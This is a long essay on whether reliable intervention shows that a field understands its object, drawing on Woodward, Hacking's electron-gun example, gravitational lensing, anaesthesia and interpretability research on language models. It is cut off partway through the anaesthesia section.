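# Reliable intervention as a test of whether a field understands its object

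## What the test claims, and the terms needed to apply it

A long tradition in philosophy ties knowledge of causes to the power to change things: if C causes E, then changing C in the right way will change E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces this idea from R. G. Collingwood's work of 1940 to James Woodward's since the 1990s, and notes that statisticians and designers of experiments accepted it while most philosophers were still unsympathetic. The idea can be extended to a test for whole fields of research, which counts a field as knowing its object if it can change that object predictably. Ian Hacking made this kind of argument from what physicists can do with electrons. Artificial neural networks are an obvious new object for the test because researchers can change any number inside one and run it again.

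The test has a strong version, in which reliable intervention proves understanding, and a weak version, in which it is only evidence of understanding, with a weight that depends on the kind of intervention. Reliability means how often, and how evenly across cases, an intervention has the intended effect. Understanding means being able to say correctly how a thing would behave under changes that nobody has tried yet, and why.

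A 1944 example from the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, quoted in Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), counts against the strong version. A driver on a flat, dry road measures how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the gas pedal. The resulting table may be very accurate, and the driver can use it to hold the car at any speed he likes. But he learns nothing from it about the car's inner mechanism. The table may also fail at any time, because a slope, a headwind, a different fuel mixture or clean spark plugs would change how speed depends on pedal pressure.

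The driver has local control, meaning that he can produce the effect under the conditions he tried without knowing why it works or where it stops working. A defender of the strong version could reply that control that fails on a hill was never reliable. This reply has some force, but it gives up the strong version, because the test now depends on the range of conditions over which success holds, and that range is a matter of degree.

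### What counts as an intervention

People can change a thing in many ways without learning anything about it, so Woodward sets four conditions on an intervention. A drug trial shows what each condition is for. Let X be the drug and Y be recovery. The researchers intervene by giving the drug to some patients and withholding it from others.

1. The act must change X, and the change in X must be due to the act alone. If the patients never swallow the pills, the trial tests nothing.
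2. The change must be one that matters according to the claim under test. If the claim implies the same rate of recovery at either of two doses, moving patients from one dose to the other cannot check it.
3. The act must reach Y only by way of X. Patients who learn that they are getting the drug may become hopeful and recover for that reason, and then the act has a second route to recovery. Effects of the drug itself, such as the death of a bacterium, lie on the proper route and do no harm.
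4. The act must not go together with other causes of Y. If the healthier patients end up in the treatment group, they will recover more often whatever the drug does.

An intervention is fat-handed if it breaks the third condition by changing causes of the outcome other than its target. Much of the trouble in later cases comes from interventions that were fat-handed but did not seem so to the people who made them.

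Woodward's second example is a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both low readings and storms, so the two go together although neither causes the other. Suppose an experimenter picks a reading with a random number generator and drives a nail through the dial to hold it there. The readings no longer correlate with storms. If he had instead moved the dial by changing the air pressure, the correlation would have remained, and he would have wrongly concluded from a successful manipulation that the reading causes storms.

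The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a stricter version of the first condition, in which the intervention must control X completely, so that X's usual causes no longer influence it. The nail meets this condition, but some of the most common interventions on neural networks don't, because they only add to a quantity and leave its usual causes at work.

All four conditions use causal terms, so they cannot define causation in non-causal terms. Woodward accepts this but argues that the circularity is harmless, because an experimenter needs to know about other causal relations in the system but need not already know the one under test. That seems logically right, but it creates a practical problem for a young field. The less its researchers know about the rest of the system, the less able they are to check that an intervention reached the outcome by only one route.

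### Explanation and the range of a relation

The test links intervention to understanding through a claim about explanation. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) holds that to explain something is to be able to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His example is the electric field around a long charged wire. The textbook derivation gives the strength of the field, including what it would be at twice the distance, with half the charge, or with the wire bent into a circle. It also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron.

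A relation can answer such questions only where it continues to hold when someone changes the quantities in it, a property Woodward calls invariance. A relation that holds under no intervention, like the one between barometers and storms, falls below the threshold for explaining anything. Above that threshold, the wider the range over which a relation is invariant, the deeper the explanations it can support. Haavelmo's pedal table passes the threshold, but it explains the car's speed only shallowly and only while the road stays flat.

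*Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward 2003) explains what "wider" can mean by listing seven ways in which one relation can be more invariant than another. Its running example is a plant whose height equals one constant times the water it gets, plus another constant times the fertiliser, plus an error term. The rule may hold well for modest amounts. If someone delivers the water with a high-pressure hose, the rule fails because the hose damages the plant. This failure doesn't count against the rule, since the hose affects height other than through the amount of water. If someone pours a season's water on the plant on the last day, the intervention may affect height only through the water, but the rule still fails because "total water" is too coarse a quantity. Replacing it with the amount of water in each week fixes the rule.

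They think the most fundamental way to improve a rule is to include a condition that a shallower rule treated as background. Galileo's law of fall relates height and time for objects near the surface of the earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also cover a fall on Mars.

However, Hitchcock and Woodward point out that in biology and the social sciences, a low-level rule fitted to local data is often more accurate under local conditions than the deeper theory. An account that is less accurate than a crude rule under familiar conditions may therefore still be the deeper of the two. Finding out which is deeper requires comparing them outside those conditions.

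Woodward's 1997 paper adds a second sign of understanding. If the terms in a set of equations stand for distinct mechanisms, it should be possible to change one mechanism without changing the others, for example to change how water affects the plant without changing how fertiliser affects it. A system that allows this behaves like a machine whose parts can be changed separately, and Woodward writes that someone who represents it this way has achieved "a kind of understanding of its behavior".

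### A spring stretched too far

A steel spring is a simple example of all this. It has 20 coils, each 10 millimetres across, wound from wire 1 millimetre thick. Someone hangs weights on it and finds that every centimetre of stretch takes 5 newtons of force. This is Hooke's law, F = −kx, where x is the stretch, k is the stiffness (here 500 newtons per metre) and the minus sign shows that the spring pulls back against the stretch. At 2 centimetres, F = −500 × 0.02 = −10 newtons, and at 4 centimetres it is −20 newtons. Within this range, anyone with the formula can reliably produce any force they choose.

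At an extension of 8 centimetres, the formula gives 40 newtons. The real spring pulls with less force, and after the weights come off it stays longer than it was originally. Neither F = −kx nor any measurement made between 0 and 4 centimetres shows that this will happen.

An account of what happens inside the wire does show that Hooke's law will fail if the spring is stretched too far. Atoms in steel sit where their energy is lowest, and close to the bottom of a smooth energy valley the curve is nearly a parabola, U = U₀ + ½cδ², where δ is the displacement and c is a constant. Force is minus the slope of that curve, −cδ, so it is proportional to displacement. This gives Hooke's law for small displacements and explains why so many materials obey it. Stretching a coil spring mostly twists its wire, which pushes layers of atoms sideways past one another. Steel crystals contain faults, called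 dislocations, that let these layers slip permanently once the stress is high enough.

The engineer can calculate the stretch at which this begins, and so where the law fails, without overstretching the spring. The highest shear stress in the wire is roughly 8FD/πd³, where F is the force on the spring, D is the width of the coil and d is the thickness of the wire. (The exact formula includes a correction for curvature, which lowers the calculated stretch somewhat.) Suppose a test on a straight piece of the same wire shows that slip starts at 800 megapascals, a plausible figure for spring steel. Solving for F at that stress gives about 31 newtons, which at 500 newtons per metre is a stretch of 6.3 centimetres.

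The same account covers springs that nobody has wound yet. With 10 coils instead of 20, the stiffness doubles to 1,000 newtons per metre and the limit halves to about 3.1 centimetres. Someone who has only the first spring's table would have to measure the new spring. The account is still incomplete, since the slip stress of a given steel comes from a test rather than from atomic theory alone. But it explains more than the table does, and it shows what remains unexplained.

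Woodward gives a parallel example using two gas laws. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume and temperature. For one mole of gas, the van der Waals law, (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, adds two molecular terms, a for the attraction between molecules and b for their size. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in 25 litres, the two laws give pressures within half a per cent of each other. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives 5.0 megapascals and the van der Waals law gives 4.0, which is close to the real pressure. For any given gas, the van der Waals law holds wherever the ideal gas law does and under some conditions where the ideal gas law fails, so its range is clearly wider.

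### Understanding as grasp

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks instead tie understanding to the intelligibility of theories. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), they call a theory intelligible to scientists in a given context if those scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. On their view, understanding a phenomenon requires an intelligible theory of it that also meets the usual standards of logic and evidence. They illustrate this with the theory of gases. Heating a gas in a closed vessel makes its molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise. A student can see this without using a formula or handling a gas.

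Woodward focuses on whether a relation holds under intervention, which is a fact about the gas. De Regt and Dieks also consider what users of a theory can do with it. One can be present without the other. A computer simulation might correctly answer every what-if question about a gas even though nobody who ran it could predict any of the answers. Scientists can also reason fluently about the inside of a star, although no one has ever intervened on one. Understanding, as defined at the start, needs something from both accounts because it requires correct answers about untried changes and the reason why they are correct.

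### What researchers can change in a language model

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The model turns the prompt into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt. Each layer computes its output using a second set of numbers, the weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's probabilities fit a large body of text. After training, the weights stay the same for every prompt.

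Researchers can therefore intervene in four places. The easiest is the prompt, where they can swap one word and compare the outputs. They can also change the activations while the model is running, by overwriting some of them with values from another prompt, setting them to zero, or adding a steering vector, a direction meant to push the output toward or away from some concept. They can edit the weights directly, which affects every prompt from then on. Finally, they can change the training data and let further training (fine-tuning, if the model is already finished) alter the weights. They choose the examples, but the training procedure determines which of the millions or billions of weights change and by how much.

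This access is greater than experimenters in medicine have, but it does not make the interventions clean. A steering vector adds to what the model has already computed and leaves the usual causes of the activations at work, so it fails the encyclopedia's strict version of the first condition. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that overwriting activations can also change how the rest of the network processes what reaches it, so the effect may partly reflect where the new values came from or how strongly the researcher applied them.

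### Three levels of causal evidence

How much an experiment on a model can establish depends on the kind of question it answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply his scheme to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Their main rule is that evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next.

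Association comes first. Joshi and colleagues imagine researchers who record a model's activations at layer 12 while it reads texts with positive or negative sentiment, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two using only the activations. On new texts the probe is right 92 per cent of the time. This result justifies the claim that sentiment is decodable from layer 12, but not the claim that the model represents sentiment there, because the information may be present without affecting what the model goes on to compute. Joshi and colleagues cite two studies of real models that support this concern. John Hewitt and Percy Liang found in 2019 that probes can also learn randomly assigned labels, and Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that how easily a property could be decoded did not track how much it mattered to the model's task.

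Even unlimited observation can leave two accounts tied in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an algebraic case, adapted here with simple numbers and no error terms. Suppose Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. Observation will show that Z = 7X, which fits equally well with a rival account in which X acts on Z directly and Y plays no part. If someone keeps X at 1 and forces Y to 0, Z falls from 7 to 1 on the first account but stays at 7 on the rival account. Pearl marks the difference between observing a value and setting it with a "do" operator. P(Z | Y = 0) is the probability of Z when someone observes that Y is 0, and P(Z | do(Y = 0)) is the probability of Z when someone sets Y to 0.

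At the level of intervention, the researchers change the activations instead of only reading them. Suppose they push layer 12 along the direction the probe found, and the model writes warmer film reviews. They can now claim that this change shifts the sentiment of the output under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found *the* sentiment mechanism, because other parts of the network might do the same job and the direction might also carry politeness or enthusiasm. Joshi and colleagues conclude that successful steering in general identifies a handle for control, and that showing the model represents the concept takes further evidence, such as evidence that the effect carries over to other kinds of text and stays specific to the concept.

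Counterfactual questions concern a single case. For example, if a model judged a review to be negative, would it have judged the same review positive had the activations at layer 12 been different and everything else the same? Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer the hidden factors that explain the actual run, make the change, and compute the new outcome with those factors held fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, overwriting activations performs only the second step.

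That verdict may be too strict for changes described only in numbers. Nobody can both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run one prompt twice with the same random seed and change only layer 12. The difficulty returns when the question is about sentiment. The researcher then has to decide which numbers represent sentiment, and whether the change should hold fixed the review's topic or the bluntness of its wording. Rerunning the prompt can't settle those choices.

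Even at the higher levels, several accounts can fit all the evidence equally well. This is called non-identifiability, and telling the accounts apart takes a new kind of interaction. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. A person can look at them, weigh them and pick them up without finding any difference, until someone brings a magnet. Likewise, if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts that researchers use, no analysis of those texts will separate a sentiment direction from a topic direction.

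Claims in the field are often stronger than these distinctions allow, or at least sound that way. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half as stronger than their evidence supported. The figure is rough because the papers were not a stratified sample, language models annotated the claims under human oversight, and words such as "encodes" may be conventional usage more than causal claims.

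Some researchers would say that none of this matters if the intervention works. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by their results on well-chosen proxy tasks, where success would mean progress toward some final goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also account for that success but would lead to failure at the goal. This objection doesn't affect Haavelmo's driver if he never leaves the flat road, but it does affect people who rely on an intervention to keep a model safe on prompts that no one has written yet, because they need it to work outside the tested range.

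### Six questions for every case

The weak version of the test needs a way to weigh one success against another. The following list is this report's summary of the arguments above, and none of the sources proposes it in this form.

1. **Was the effect predicted from a mechanism beforehand?** A mechanism is the parts of a system together with the causal steps by which they produce a behaviour. If researchers name the steps first and the result second, they have less room to fit the story to the outcome.
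2. **Over what range does it hold?** Haavelmo's table and the first 4 centimetres of the spring look perfect until someone leaves the range.
3. **What else changed?** Side effects are the usual sign of a fat-handed intervention.
4. **Does it beat a baseline?** A baseline is a simpler method that needs no account of the inside of the system. If asking the model politely in the prompt works as well as editing its activations, the success of the edit is weak evidence that anyone understands the activations.
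5. **Would a rival account predict the same success?** If so, the success cannot decide between the two.
6. **Does success carry over to a new system with less work?** The engineer who knows how wire yields can calculate the limits of the next spring, while the owner of the table has to measure them.

A single good experiment can largely answer the first five. The last is the most relevant to a whole field, because answering it takes a series of cases. If researchers need as much trial and error for the tenth system as for the first, they have only ten instances of local control.

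## Electron beams and gravitational lenses: the origin and first limits of the test

The philosopher Ian Hacking dated his realism about electrons to a conversation with a friend about a search for free quarks. Quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, carry one third or two thirds of an electron's charge, and physicists wanted to know whether one could exist on its own. The experimenters put a charge on a niobium ball weighing less than a ten-thousandth of a gram and changed it gradually, watching for the point where it went from positive to negative. Ordinary matter carries charge in whole multiples of the electron's charge, so a normal ball passes through exactly zero. A ball with a stray quark might skip zero, going from plus one third to minus two thirds.

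Hacking asked how anyone changes the charge on such a ball. The friend answered that they sprayed it with positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts, to raise the charge and with electrons to lower it. Sankey (2012), in *Reference, Success and Entity Realism*, quotes Hacking's conclusion from his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*: "if you can spray them then they are real." The quarks were still in doubt, but Hacking was convinced that electrons and positrons were real because physicists were using them as tools to look for something else.

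Hacking was entering an old dispute about whether the unobservable things in scientific theories exist. Realists argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Miller recounts in *What is Hacking's Argument for Entity Realism?* that Larry Laudan had answered in 1981 with a long list of successful theories that turned out to be false. Hacking wanted a realism that could withstand Laudan's examples, so he defended the existence of some of the things theories mention without defending the truth of the theories, a position known as entity realism. He did not offer it as a test of whether a field understands its object.

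### The polarised electron gun

Hacking's main example was PEGGY II, an electron gun at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Physicists built it to test whether the scattering of electrons off a target respects parity, meaning that it looks the same in a mirror. An electron is right-handed if its spin points along its direction of motion and left-handed if its spin points the opposite way. A mirror swaps the two, so if the process respects parity, the target will scatter left-handed and right-handed electrons equally often.

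Physicists already knew that electromagnetism respects parity and that the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, violates it. In 1967 Steven Weinberg proposed a model that joined the two forces. It implied that electrons scatter mostly through electromagnetism, with a small contribution from the weak force that would make the scattering uneven by about one part in ten thousand.

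Prescott (1992) recalls in *Weak-Electromagnetic Interference in Polarized eD Scattering* that the first PEGGY could not detect this because it produced only about 2 billion electrons per pulse, and reversing the magnetic field to flip their spins also disturbed the beam. In 1974 Edward Garwin, H. C. Siegmann and Dan Pierce proposed a new source made of the semiconductor gallium arsenide. With a stronger beam, a better spectrometer and a longer target, the team expected to collect data about 3,750 times as fast.

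The new gun starts with a laser that fires 120 pulses a second. Each pulse passes through a Pockels cell, a crystal that makes the light's electric field rotate. The sign of the voltage across the cell sets the direction of rotation. The light then hits the gallium arsenide and lifts electrons into a higher energy band. The electrons take up angular momentum from the light, so the light's direction of rotation determines which way most of their spins point. A treated surface lets them escape, and the accelerator drives them into 30 centimetres of liquid deuterium.

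The designers therefore relied on several properties of electrons. Their charge allows electric and magnetic fields to accelerate and steer them, their spin responds to polarised light in a known way, and their magnetism makes the spin turn as the beam goes round a bend. *Parity Non-Conservation in Inelastic Electron Scattering* (Prescott, Atwood and colleagues, 1978) reports an average polarisation of 0.37, so about 68 per cent of the spins pointed the intended way and the rest the other way.

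They defined the asymmetry as A = (Y₊ − Y₋)/(Y₊ + Y₋), where Y₊ and Y₋ are the yields of scattered electrons from right-handed and left-handed beams. After correcting for incomplete polarisation, they found A = (−9.5 ± 1.6) × 10⁻⁵ × Q², where Q² measures how hard the electrons hit the target. At the average Q² of 1.6, A is about −0.00015. With perfectly polarised beams, about 100,015 left-handed electrons would have scattered for every 99,985 right-handed ones.

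Measuring such a small difference takes many electrons. The random error in a count of N is about √N, so a precision of one part in 100,000 requires counting about 10 billion electrons. About 1,000 scattered electrons reached the detectors with each pulse, so counting that many takes 10 million pulses, or 23 hours of beam.

### Checking that the spin was responsible

In 1977, two other groups, in Seattle and Oxford, looked for the same violation of parity in light passing through bismuth vapour. Both found nothing and announced that Weinberg's model had made a false prediction. According to Prescott, they were mistaken, and both later found the effect with improved experiments. Prescott's team thought it might well find nothing either, so it put extra work into showing that its apparatus could detect an effect if there was one.

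The opposite danger was a false positive. Reversing the voltage on the Pockels cell might shift the beam slightly as well as flip the spins, and the shift could change the count. The intervention would then be fat-handed, in the sense of the previous section. Prescott and colleagues measured the position, angle, energy and current of every pulse and corrected for the differences they found. A random number generator chose the sign of the voltage each time, so slow drifts in the equipment could not correlate with the spin direction. The team also ran the procedure with an ordinary unpolarised beam and got a result close to zero.

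The most informative checks used what physicists already knew about electrons and light. Rotating a prism in front of the Pockels cell by 90 degrees should swap left-handed and right-handed electrons without changing the voltages. When the team did this, the measured asymmetry changed sign. It disappeared at 45 degrees, where the electrons should have been unpolarised.

Changing the beam's energy was a further test. Magnets bent the beam through 24.5 degrees on its way to the target, which turned the electrons' spin relative to their direction of motion by an angle of πE/3.237, with E in billions of electronvolts. At 19.4 the angle was 6π, or three full turns, so the electrons arrived with their original handedness. At 17.8 it was 5.5π, which left the spins pointing sideways, and at 16.2 it was 5π, which reversed them. The asymmetry vanished at 17.8 and changed sign at 16.2. A beam shift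 caused by the voltage would not be expected to produce this pattern.

### From a tool to a real thing

Hacking (1997), in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, a reprint of a 1982 essay, describes entities like these electrons as "instruments not for thinking but for doing". He denies inferring the reality of electrons from the success of the gun. Its builders already took electrons for granted, and relied on what he calls a modest number of home truths about them to study something else.

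Theories of the electron had changed repeatedly since the 1890s, and Hacking expected them to change again. He nonetheless held that J. J. Thomson, Lorentz, Bohr and Millikan were all finding out about the same kind of thing. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, quotes his remark that PEGGY II would still work "even if present quantum electrodynamics turns out to need radical revision".

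That may be a good reason to believe in electrons, but it is a much weaker reason to think that physicists understand them, since Hacking's point is that the gun would go on working even if their best theory were wrong. Sidzińska takes an example of successful intervention without understanding from Robert Nola. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis thought that doctors were carrying "cadaveric particles" from corpses to women in labour. He had the doctors wash their hands, and fewer women died of childbed fever. The particles were real, and we now call them bacteria, but Semmelweis had no theory of infection and could not have said what else they would do.

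The physicists at Stanford were in a better position. They could predict how the asymmetry would change at energies they had not yet tried, and explain why, so they did understand how an electron's spin behaves in a magnetic field. That understanding is fairly narrow, and their aim was to learn about the weak force. The result helped them choose between theories of that force. It ruled out a class of models in which the underlying forces respect parity. It agreed well with Weinberg's model when the model's one adjustable quantity was set to about 0.20, a value consistent with neutrino experiments. A rival "hybrid" model fitted only if the same quantity was below about 0.1.

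None of this required manipulating the particles that carry the weak force. Miller notes that Hacking's criterion excludes those particles from the things we should believe in. So even in Hacking's favourite example, the physicists controlled electrons but gained much of their new understanding about the weak force.

### Theory in the design

Many critics replied that nobody could have built the gun without theory. Sidzińska reports Margaret Morrison's 1990 argument that home truths generally come as parts of larger theories, so a physicist can't accept the home truths and stay neutral about the theories. David Resnik argued that anyone who uses an electron in an experiment already claims to know something about what it does. Alan Musgrave made a similar point when he said that someone who believes in hobgoblins, but has no beliefs about what they do or what they are like, believes nothing.

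Prescott's history gives the critics some support. The designers expected a polarisation of about 50 per cent from the quantum rules for how electrons take up angular momentum from light, and they planned the experiment around the sensitivity that Weinberg's model required. Hacking instead emphasised that researchers came across the polarising properties of gallium arsenide by chance during unrelated work. Both accounts can be true, since the material may have been found by luck while the people who turned it into an electron gun used a good deal of theory.

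Hacking could answer Musgrave that experimenters know an enormous amount about how electrons behave, but that this knowledge doesn't commit them to a full theory of what electrons are. Ruyant, in *Extracting Ontological Commitments from Experimental Practice*, adds that an entity realist can accept that experimenters use theories all the time. The theories may be useful within a limited range, as Newton's mechanics is at low speeds, without being literally true everywhere.

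This seems to me a reasonable defence of entity realism.

The critics' objection, however, supports the test of understanding. If the gun could work only because its designers knew how spins respond to light and magnets, then its success is evidence that they knew this. It is evidence only of the knowledge that went into the design.

### The right effect from the wrong entity

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of argument Hacking was making. Miller finds five possible readings. On one, physicists must believe in electrons because they can't do their work without treating them as real. Miller objects that religious people may be unable to practise their religion without believing in God, but that this gives nobody else a reason to believe. Also, even if physicists must believe in electrons, it doesn't follow that electrons exist.

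Sankey, following Resnik, thinks that Hacking was making an inference to the best explanation, despite his denials. On this reading, the instruments work, and their success would be very hard to explain if there were no electrons. Reiner and Pierson (1995), in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, point to a general problem with this defense of realism: its opponents dispute the legitimacy of such inferences. Sidzińska instead reads Hacking as giving no argument, and holds that successful practice simply shows what scientists already accept.

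If Sankey is right, the inference is only as good as the case against other explanations, and some historical examples pose a problem for it. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. They could turn the powdery residue of a burnt metal back into metal by heating it with charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston. The procedure works, but according to modern chemistry the charcoal removes oxygen from the residue rather than adding anything to it. Hasok Chang, whose argument Sidzińska discusses, concludes that by Hacking's standard, chemists manipulated phlogiston.

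According to Ruyant, Mauricio Suárez replies that Joseph Priestley's successes did justify a belief in phlogiston, but that stronger evidence of the same kind for oxygen later overturned it. This reply preserves the inference by making it provisional. It also means that a chemist of Priestley's time could not tell from these successes alone that the phlogiston account was wrong.

Axel Gelfert's example is the hole, the gap an electron leaves when it moves from its place in a semiconductor. A hole behaves much like a positively charged particle. PEGGY II itself made holes, since every electron that the laser lifted in the gallium arsenide left one behind. Experimenters can give such quasi-particles a spin and inject them from one film of material into another, so they pass Hacking's test. Gelfert denies that they are real, because the solid consists of atoms and electrons. Ruyant doubts that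 the example refutes entity realism, because holes might exist too, even though they depend on electrons.

Hilary Putnam, reviewing Hacking's book in the London Review of Books, stated the general difficulty: "What we manipulate does not carry its own description". A physicist can describe the same experiment as changing an electromagnetic field or as changing forces that act at a distance. Sidzińska largely accepts this. On her version of entity realism, successful intervention shows that experimenters have got hold of something real, perhaps only loosely, or perhaps of several things at once, but it doesn't show what. This is compatible with believing in electrons, but it seriously limits the test, because understanding requires a correct account of what the experimenters have got hold of.

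### Lenses that nobody can move

A gravitational lens is a mass, such as a galaxy, that bends light from an object behind it and may produce several images of that object. Sidzińska reports that Hacking, in a 1989 paper on gravitational lensing, recommended antirealism about the entities of astronomy because nobody can experiment on them. On this view, astronomers could aim for theories that fit the observations, but they had no warrant for claiming more than that.

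Dudley Shapere replied in 1993 that Hacking had misunderstood the role of experiment in science. He argued that the observable effects of gravitational lenses on light are reason enough to believe the lenses exist. Astronomers used many different models, but Shapere thought the models were converging on the truth as the field matured. Sidzińska answers that astronomers might have made the same progress while aiming only to fit the observations.

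She also defends Hacking by reading manipulation as sufficient for reality but not necessary. On that reading, being unable to manipulate a lens is no reason to doubt that it is real. This makes entity realism easier to defend, but Hacking's doubts about lenses then need some other support.

Gravitational lenses are a clear case of understanding without intervention, whatever one thinks about their reality. General relativity gives the angle by which a compact mass bends a passing ray as α = 4GM/(c²b), where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass, c is the speed of light and b is the ray's closest distance to the centre of the mass. For a ray that grazes the sun, the angle is about one two-thousandth of a degree. It would double if the mass doubled and halve if the distance doubled. The colour of the light does not appear in the formula, so a gravitational lens, unlike a glass one,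 bends red and blue light equally. Astronomers can therefore predict and explain the effects of changes that nobody will ever make.

Their predictions can also be specific. In 2014, astronomers saw four images of a single exploding star around a galaxy in a distant cluster. Several teams modelled the cluster's mass and calculated that light taking a longer route would soon produce another image at a particular place. The Hubble Space Telescope photographed it there in December 2015. Because these astronomers could not intervene on the cluster, a test that judged fields only by what they can change would rank them below Semmelweis.

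Astronomy relies on intervention indirectly, because it borrows from experimental sciences. Physicists learned in the laboratory how atoms emit light, and they have tested general relativity by flying clocks in aircraft and rockets. But these experiments intervened on atoms and clocks, and no one has intervened on a galaxy.

Being unable to intervene still limits what astronomers can learn, which gives Hacking's caution some basis. If a modeller adds a uniform sheet of mass to a lens and rescales the rest of the lens and the unseen source to match, the images keep the same positions and relative brightnesses, so those observations can't show which model is right. Someone able to move the lens or change the source might distinguish the models directly. Astronomers need another kind of observation, such as a supernova of known true brightness, and they have to wait for one to occur in the right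 place.

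## Anaesthesia and the minimal bacterial genome: control that ran ahead of understanding

Anaesthetists have long been able to produce anaesthesia without understanding well how their drugs work, whereas astronomers understand gravitational lenses that nobody can move. In 1842 Crawford Long, an American doctor, gave a patient ether and painlessly removed a growth from his neck, and in 1846 William Morton's public demonstration in Boston made the method famous. More than 300 million patients a year now receive a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review of how these drugs affect the brain. Yet about 160 years after the first operations, *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors*, a study of genetically altered mice, described the drugs' mechanisms as "only poorly understood".

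General anaesthesia rarely fails to keep patients unconscious. In 2000, Rolf Sandin and colleagues reported on interviews with 11,785 Swedish patients who had been given it. Eighteen of them, or about one in 650, had been aware while under anaesthesia. If reliable intervention were enough to show understanding, anaesthesia would be among the best-understood subjects in medicine.

### How much gas keeps a patient still

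In 1965 Edmond Eger and colleagues introduced the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), which let anaesthetists compare the potency of different gases. MAC is the concentration of a gas in the air sacs of the lungs at which half of patients do not move when a surgeon cuts them. The teaching site e-safe-anaesthesia gives values of 1.2 per cent for isoflurane, 2.0 per cent for sevoflurane and 103 per cent for nitrous oxide. The last figure means that at normal air pressure even pure nitrous oxide would not keep half of patients still, so anaesthetists combine it with other drugs. The word "minimum" is misleading because MAC is a median, as Enlund (2025) points out in *Be aware of minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), or beware of MAC*.

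The spread around the median shows how reliable a given dose is. StatPearls, a medical reference work, puts the standard deviation at about 10 per cent of MAC. If the doses patients need follow a normal curve, 2.0 per cent sevoflurane keeps half of patients still, 2.2 per cent keeps 84 per cent still, and 2.4 per cent about 98 per cent. But Enlund reports that some patients need up to 50 per cent more or less than the median, even in a fairly fit and uniform group. On that normal curve, only about one patient in 3.5 million would need 50 per cent more, so the 10 per cent figure can't hold for every kind of operation and response.

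Anaesthetists also know how MAC varies between patients. StatPearls gives MAC at a given age as MAC₄₀ × 10^(−0.00269 × (age − 40)), where MAC₄₀ is the value at age 40, so an 80-year-old needs about 78 per cent as much gas as a 40-year-old. Cooling the body by one degree lowers MAC by 4 or 5 per cent. Half a MAC of nitrous oxide and half a MAC of sevoflurane together work about as well as one MAC of either. Anaesthetists can use these rules to answer what-if questions, so by Woodward's standard the rules explain something, but they don't explain why the gases work.

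MAC, the standard measure of an anaesthetic's strength, tracks whether patients move rather than whether they are unconscious, which is what they care about most. When experimenters cut the connections between brain and spinal cord in rats, MAC stayed the same, so the gases must keep animals still mainly by acting on the spinal cord. Half of patients stop responding to spoken commands at only about a third of MAC.

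Much of the reliability of anaesthesia comes from watching the patient. Enlund advises anaesthetists to distrust the number on the monitor and adjust the dose to the patient's own responses, including the electrical activity of the brain. This weakens the reply that Haavelmo's driver never had reliable control, because a driver who watches the speedometer can hold a steady speed even uphill while knowing nothing about engines. Feedback can make control reliable over a wide range without adding understanding, so reliable intervention is not sufficient for understanding, even on a strict reading of "reliable".

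### Fatty membranes or proteins

Around 1900, Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently discovered that the more easily a substance dissolves in olive oil, the smaller the dose that anaesthetises an animal. StatPearls gives the modern form of the rule as MAC × λ ≈ 1.82 atmospheres, where λ is the ratio of the gas's concentration in olive oil to its concentration in the air above. With standard values of λ, the product is about 1.7 for halothane, 1.4 for nitrous oxide and 1.1 for isoflurane. It varies very little compared with λ, which is 160 times as large for halothane as for nitrous oxide.

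Anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in oil tend to be more potent, and the obvious explanation was that they dissolve in the fatty membranes around nerve cells and disturb them. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the correlation could have another explanation. They tested anaesthetics on a fat-free preparation of luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. A wide range of them dimmed the light at close to the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. The drugs were competing for a place on the protein with luciferin, the molecule it normally binds. A substance that dissolves easily in oil also tends to enter a greasy pocket in a protein, so the correlation fits both explanations.

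Franks and Lieb found evidence against the membrane account in 1991. Isoflurane molecules come in two mirror-image forms, which dissolve equally well in fat and disturb fatty membranes equally. But in snail nerve cells, one form was about twice as effective as the other on the most sensitive ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through the membrane. Because a protein can bind one mirror-image form more strongly than the other, this result suggested that isoflurane acts on proteins. It did not show which proteins matter in a living animal.

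### One amino acid in a mouse

One candidate was the GABA-A receptor. GABA is the main chemical that nerve cells in the brain use to quieten one another. When it binds to the receptor, a channel opens and the cell usually becomes less likely to fire. Etomidate and propofol, two injected anaesthetics, strengthen this effect. The receptor has five protein subunits, usually two α, two β and one γ, and the β subunit comes in several versions. Laboratory tests showed that changing a single amino acid in the β subunit, at position 265, greatly reduces the effect of both drugs.

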